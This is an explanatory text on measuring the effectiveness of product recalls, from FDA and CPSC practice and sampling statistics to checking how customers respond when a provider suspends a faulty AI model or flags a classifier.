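In *Recall Effectiveness*, the CPSC judges a recall by whether it reduced the hazard, informed consumers and properly encouraged them to act. A recall can do much better on one of these than another, so a single number cannot cover all three.

In an effectiveness check, the company or the regulator contacts recipients and asks whether they got the notice and what they did. The FDA's recall rules, in 21 CFR 7.42, set five levels of checking. The company contacts everyone it supplied at level A, a share between 10% and 100% that depends on the case at level B, 10% at level C, 2% at level D and nobody at level E. The FDA's calls to Philips' suppliers were a similar check, and they exposed a gap that the delivery receipts had not shown.

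Regulators should make more checks when the danger is greater, but they don't always do so. GAO's auditors reviewed the checks that CPSC staff make by visiting shops, contacting consumers or looking online. Staff usually started from 10 checks per recall and adjusted from there. They made 15 checks for a recall of more than 217,000 products with 115 reported injuries, but 20 for a recall of fewer than 2,000 products with two injuries and a lower hazard rating. GAO found no written reasons for the number of checks in the cases it sampled.

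If ten randomly chosen operators all confirm that they acted, the share of all operators who acted could still be as low as 74%, because that share would produce ten confirmations out of ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 60 out of 60 confirm, this lower limit rises to 95%. Checking every critical operator and a random sample of the others would avoid most of this uncertainty for the critical ones.

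#### When a low rate is too pessimistic

CPSC has one performance measure for recalls, the correction rate, which counts only products that consumers had repaired, replaced or refunded. In 2020, GAO gave the example of a toy from a fast food meal, which counts as uncorrected even after a parent has thrown it away.

Suppose a company recalls 10,000 toys and refunds 500, a correction rate of 5%. A survey finds that families had lost or broken 2,000 before the recall, threw away 6,000 because of it, and still have 1,500. The recall therefore removed 6,500 of the 8,000 toys in use when it began, or 81%. The survey can also mislead, because people may claim to have thrown away a toy they have forgotten about.

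In *Policy guidance on maximising product recall effectiveness*, written for the OECD, Burdon and Gupta (2020) suggest counting the products that consumers dispose of and the injuries that occur after the recall is announced. They also want companies to disclose how they calculated their figures. Their guidance covers consumer products that contain AI and mentions switching off a recalled device remotely.

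#### When a high rate is too optimistic

Remote switch-off can make a notice look more effective than it was. If a provider disables a hosted model at 2pm, 100% of customers have stopped using it by 2:01pm, including those who never open the notice. That figure shows that the switch worked, but not whether customers understood why the model stopped, found its past mistakes or told their own users.

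Suppose Ostrey suspends Tarn 5 for its 2,000 customers and phones a random 100 of them a week later. None can still use the model, and 70 know that it skipped pages, but only 35 have redone the affected summaries. The 95% interval for the share who have redone them is about 26% to 44%, so at least 1,100 customers probably still rely on incomplete summaries. Ostrey should also weight the answers by how many contracts each customer processes, since one large law firm may hold more incomplete summaries than a hundred small ones.

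Asking about the summaries also helps Ostrey decide what to do next. If most customers knew of the fault but had not redone the work, a second notice repeating the explanation would add little, and a tool that lists the affected files might help more. If most had not heard of the fault, Ostrey should change the channel or the wording.

A provider can't tell how many people have deleted their copies of downloaded weights. It can still repeat Nguyen and colleagues' search of public code to see which projects drop the model over time. If its staff could write to only half of the projects' owners in the first week, they could choose that half at random and compare the two groups before writing to the rest. The flagged classifier was in 449 repositories, so each group would have about 224, enough for a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in removals from 10% to 20%.
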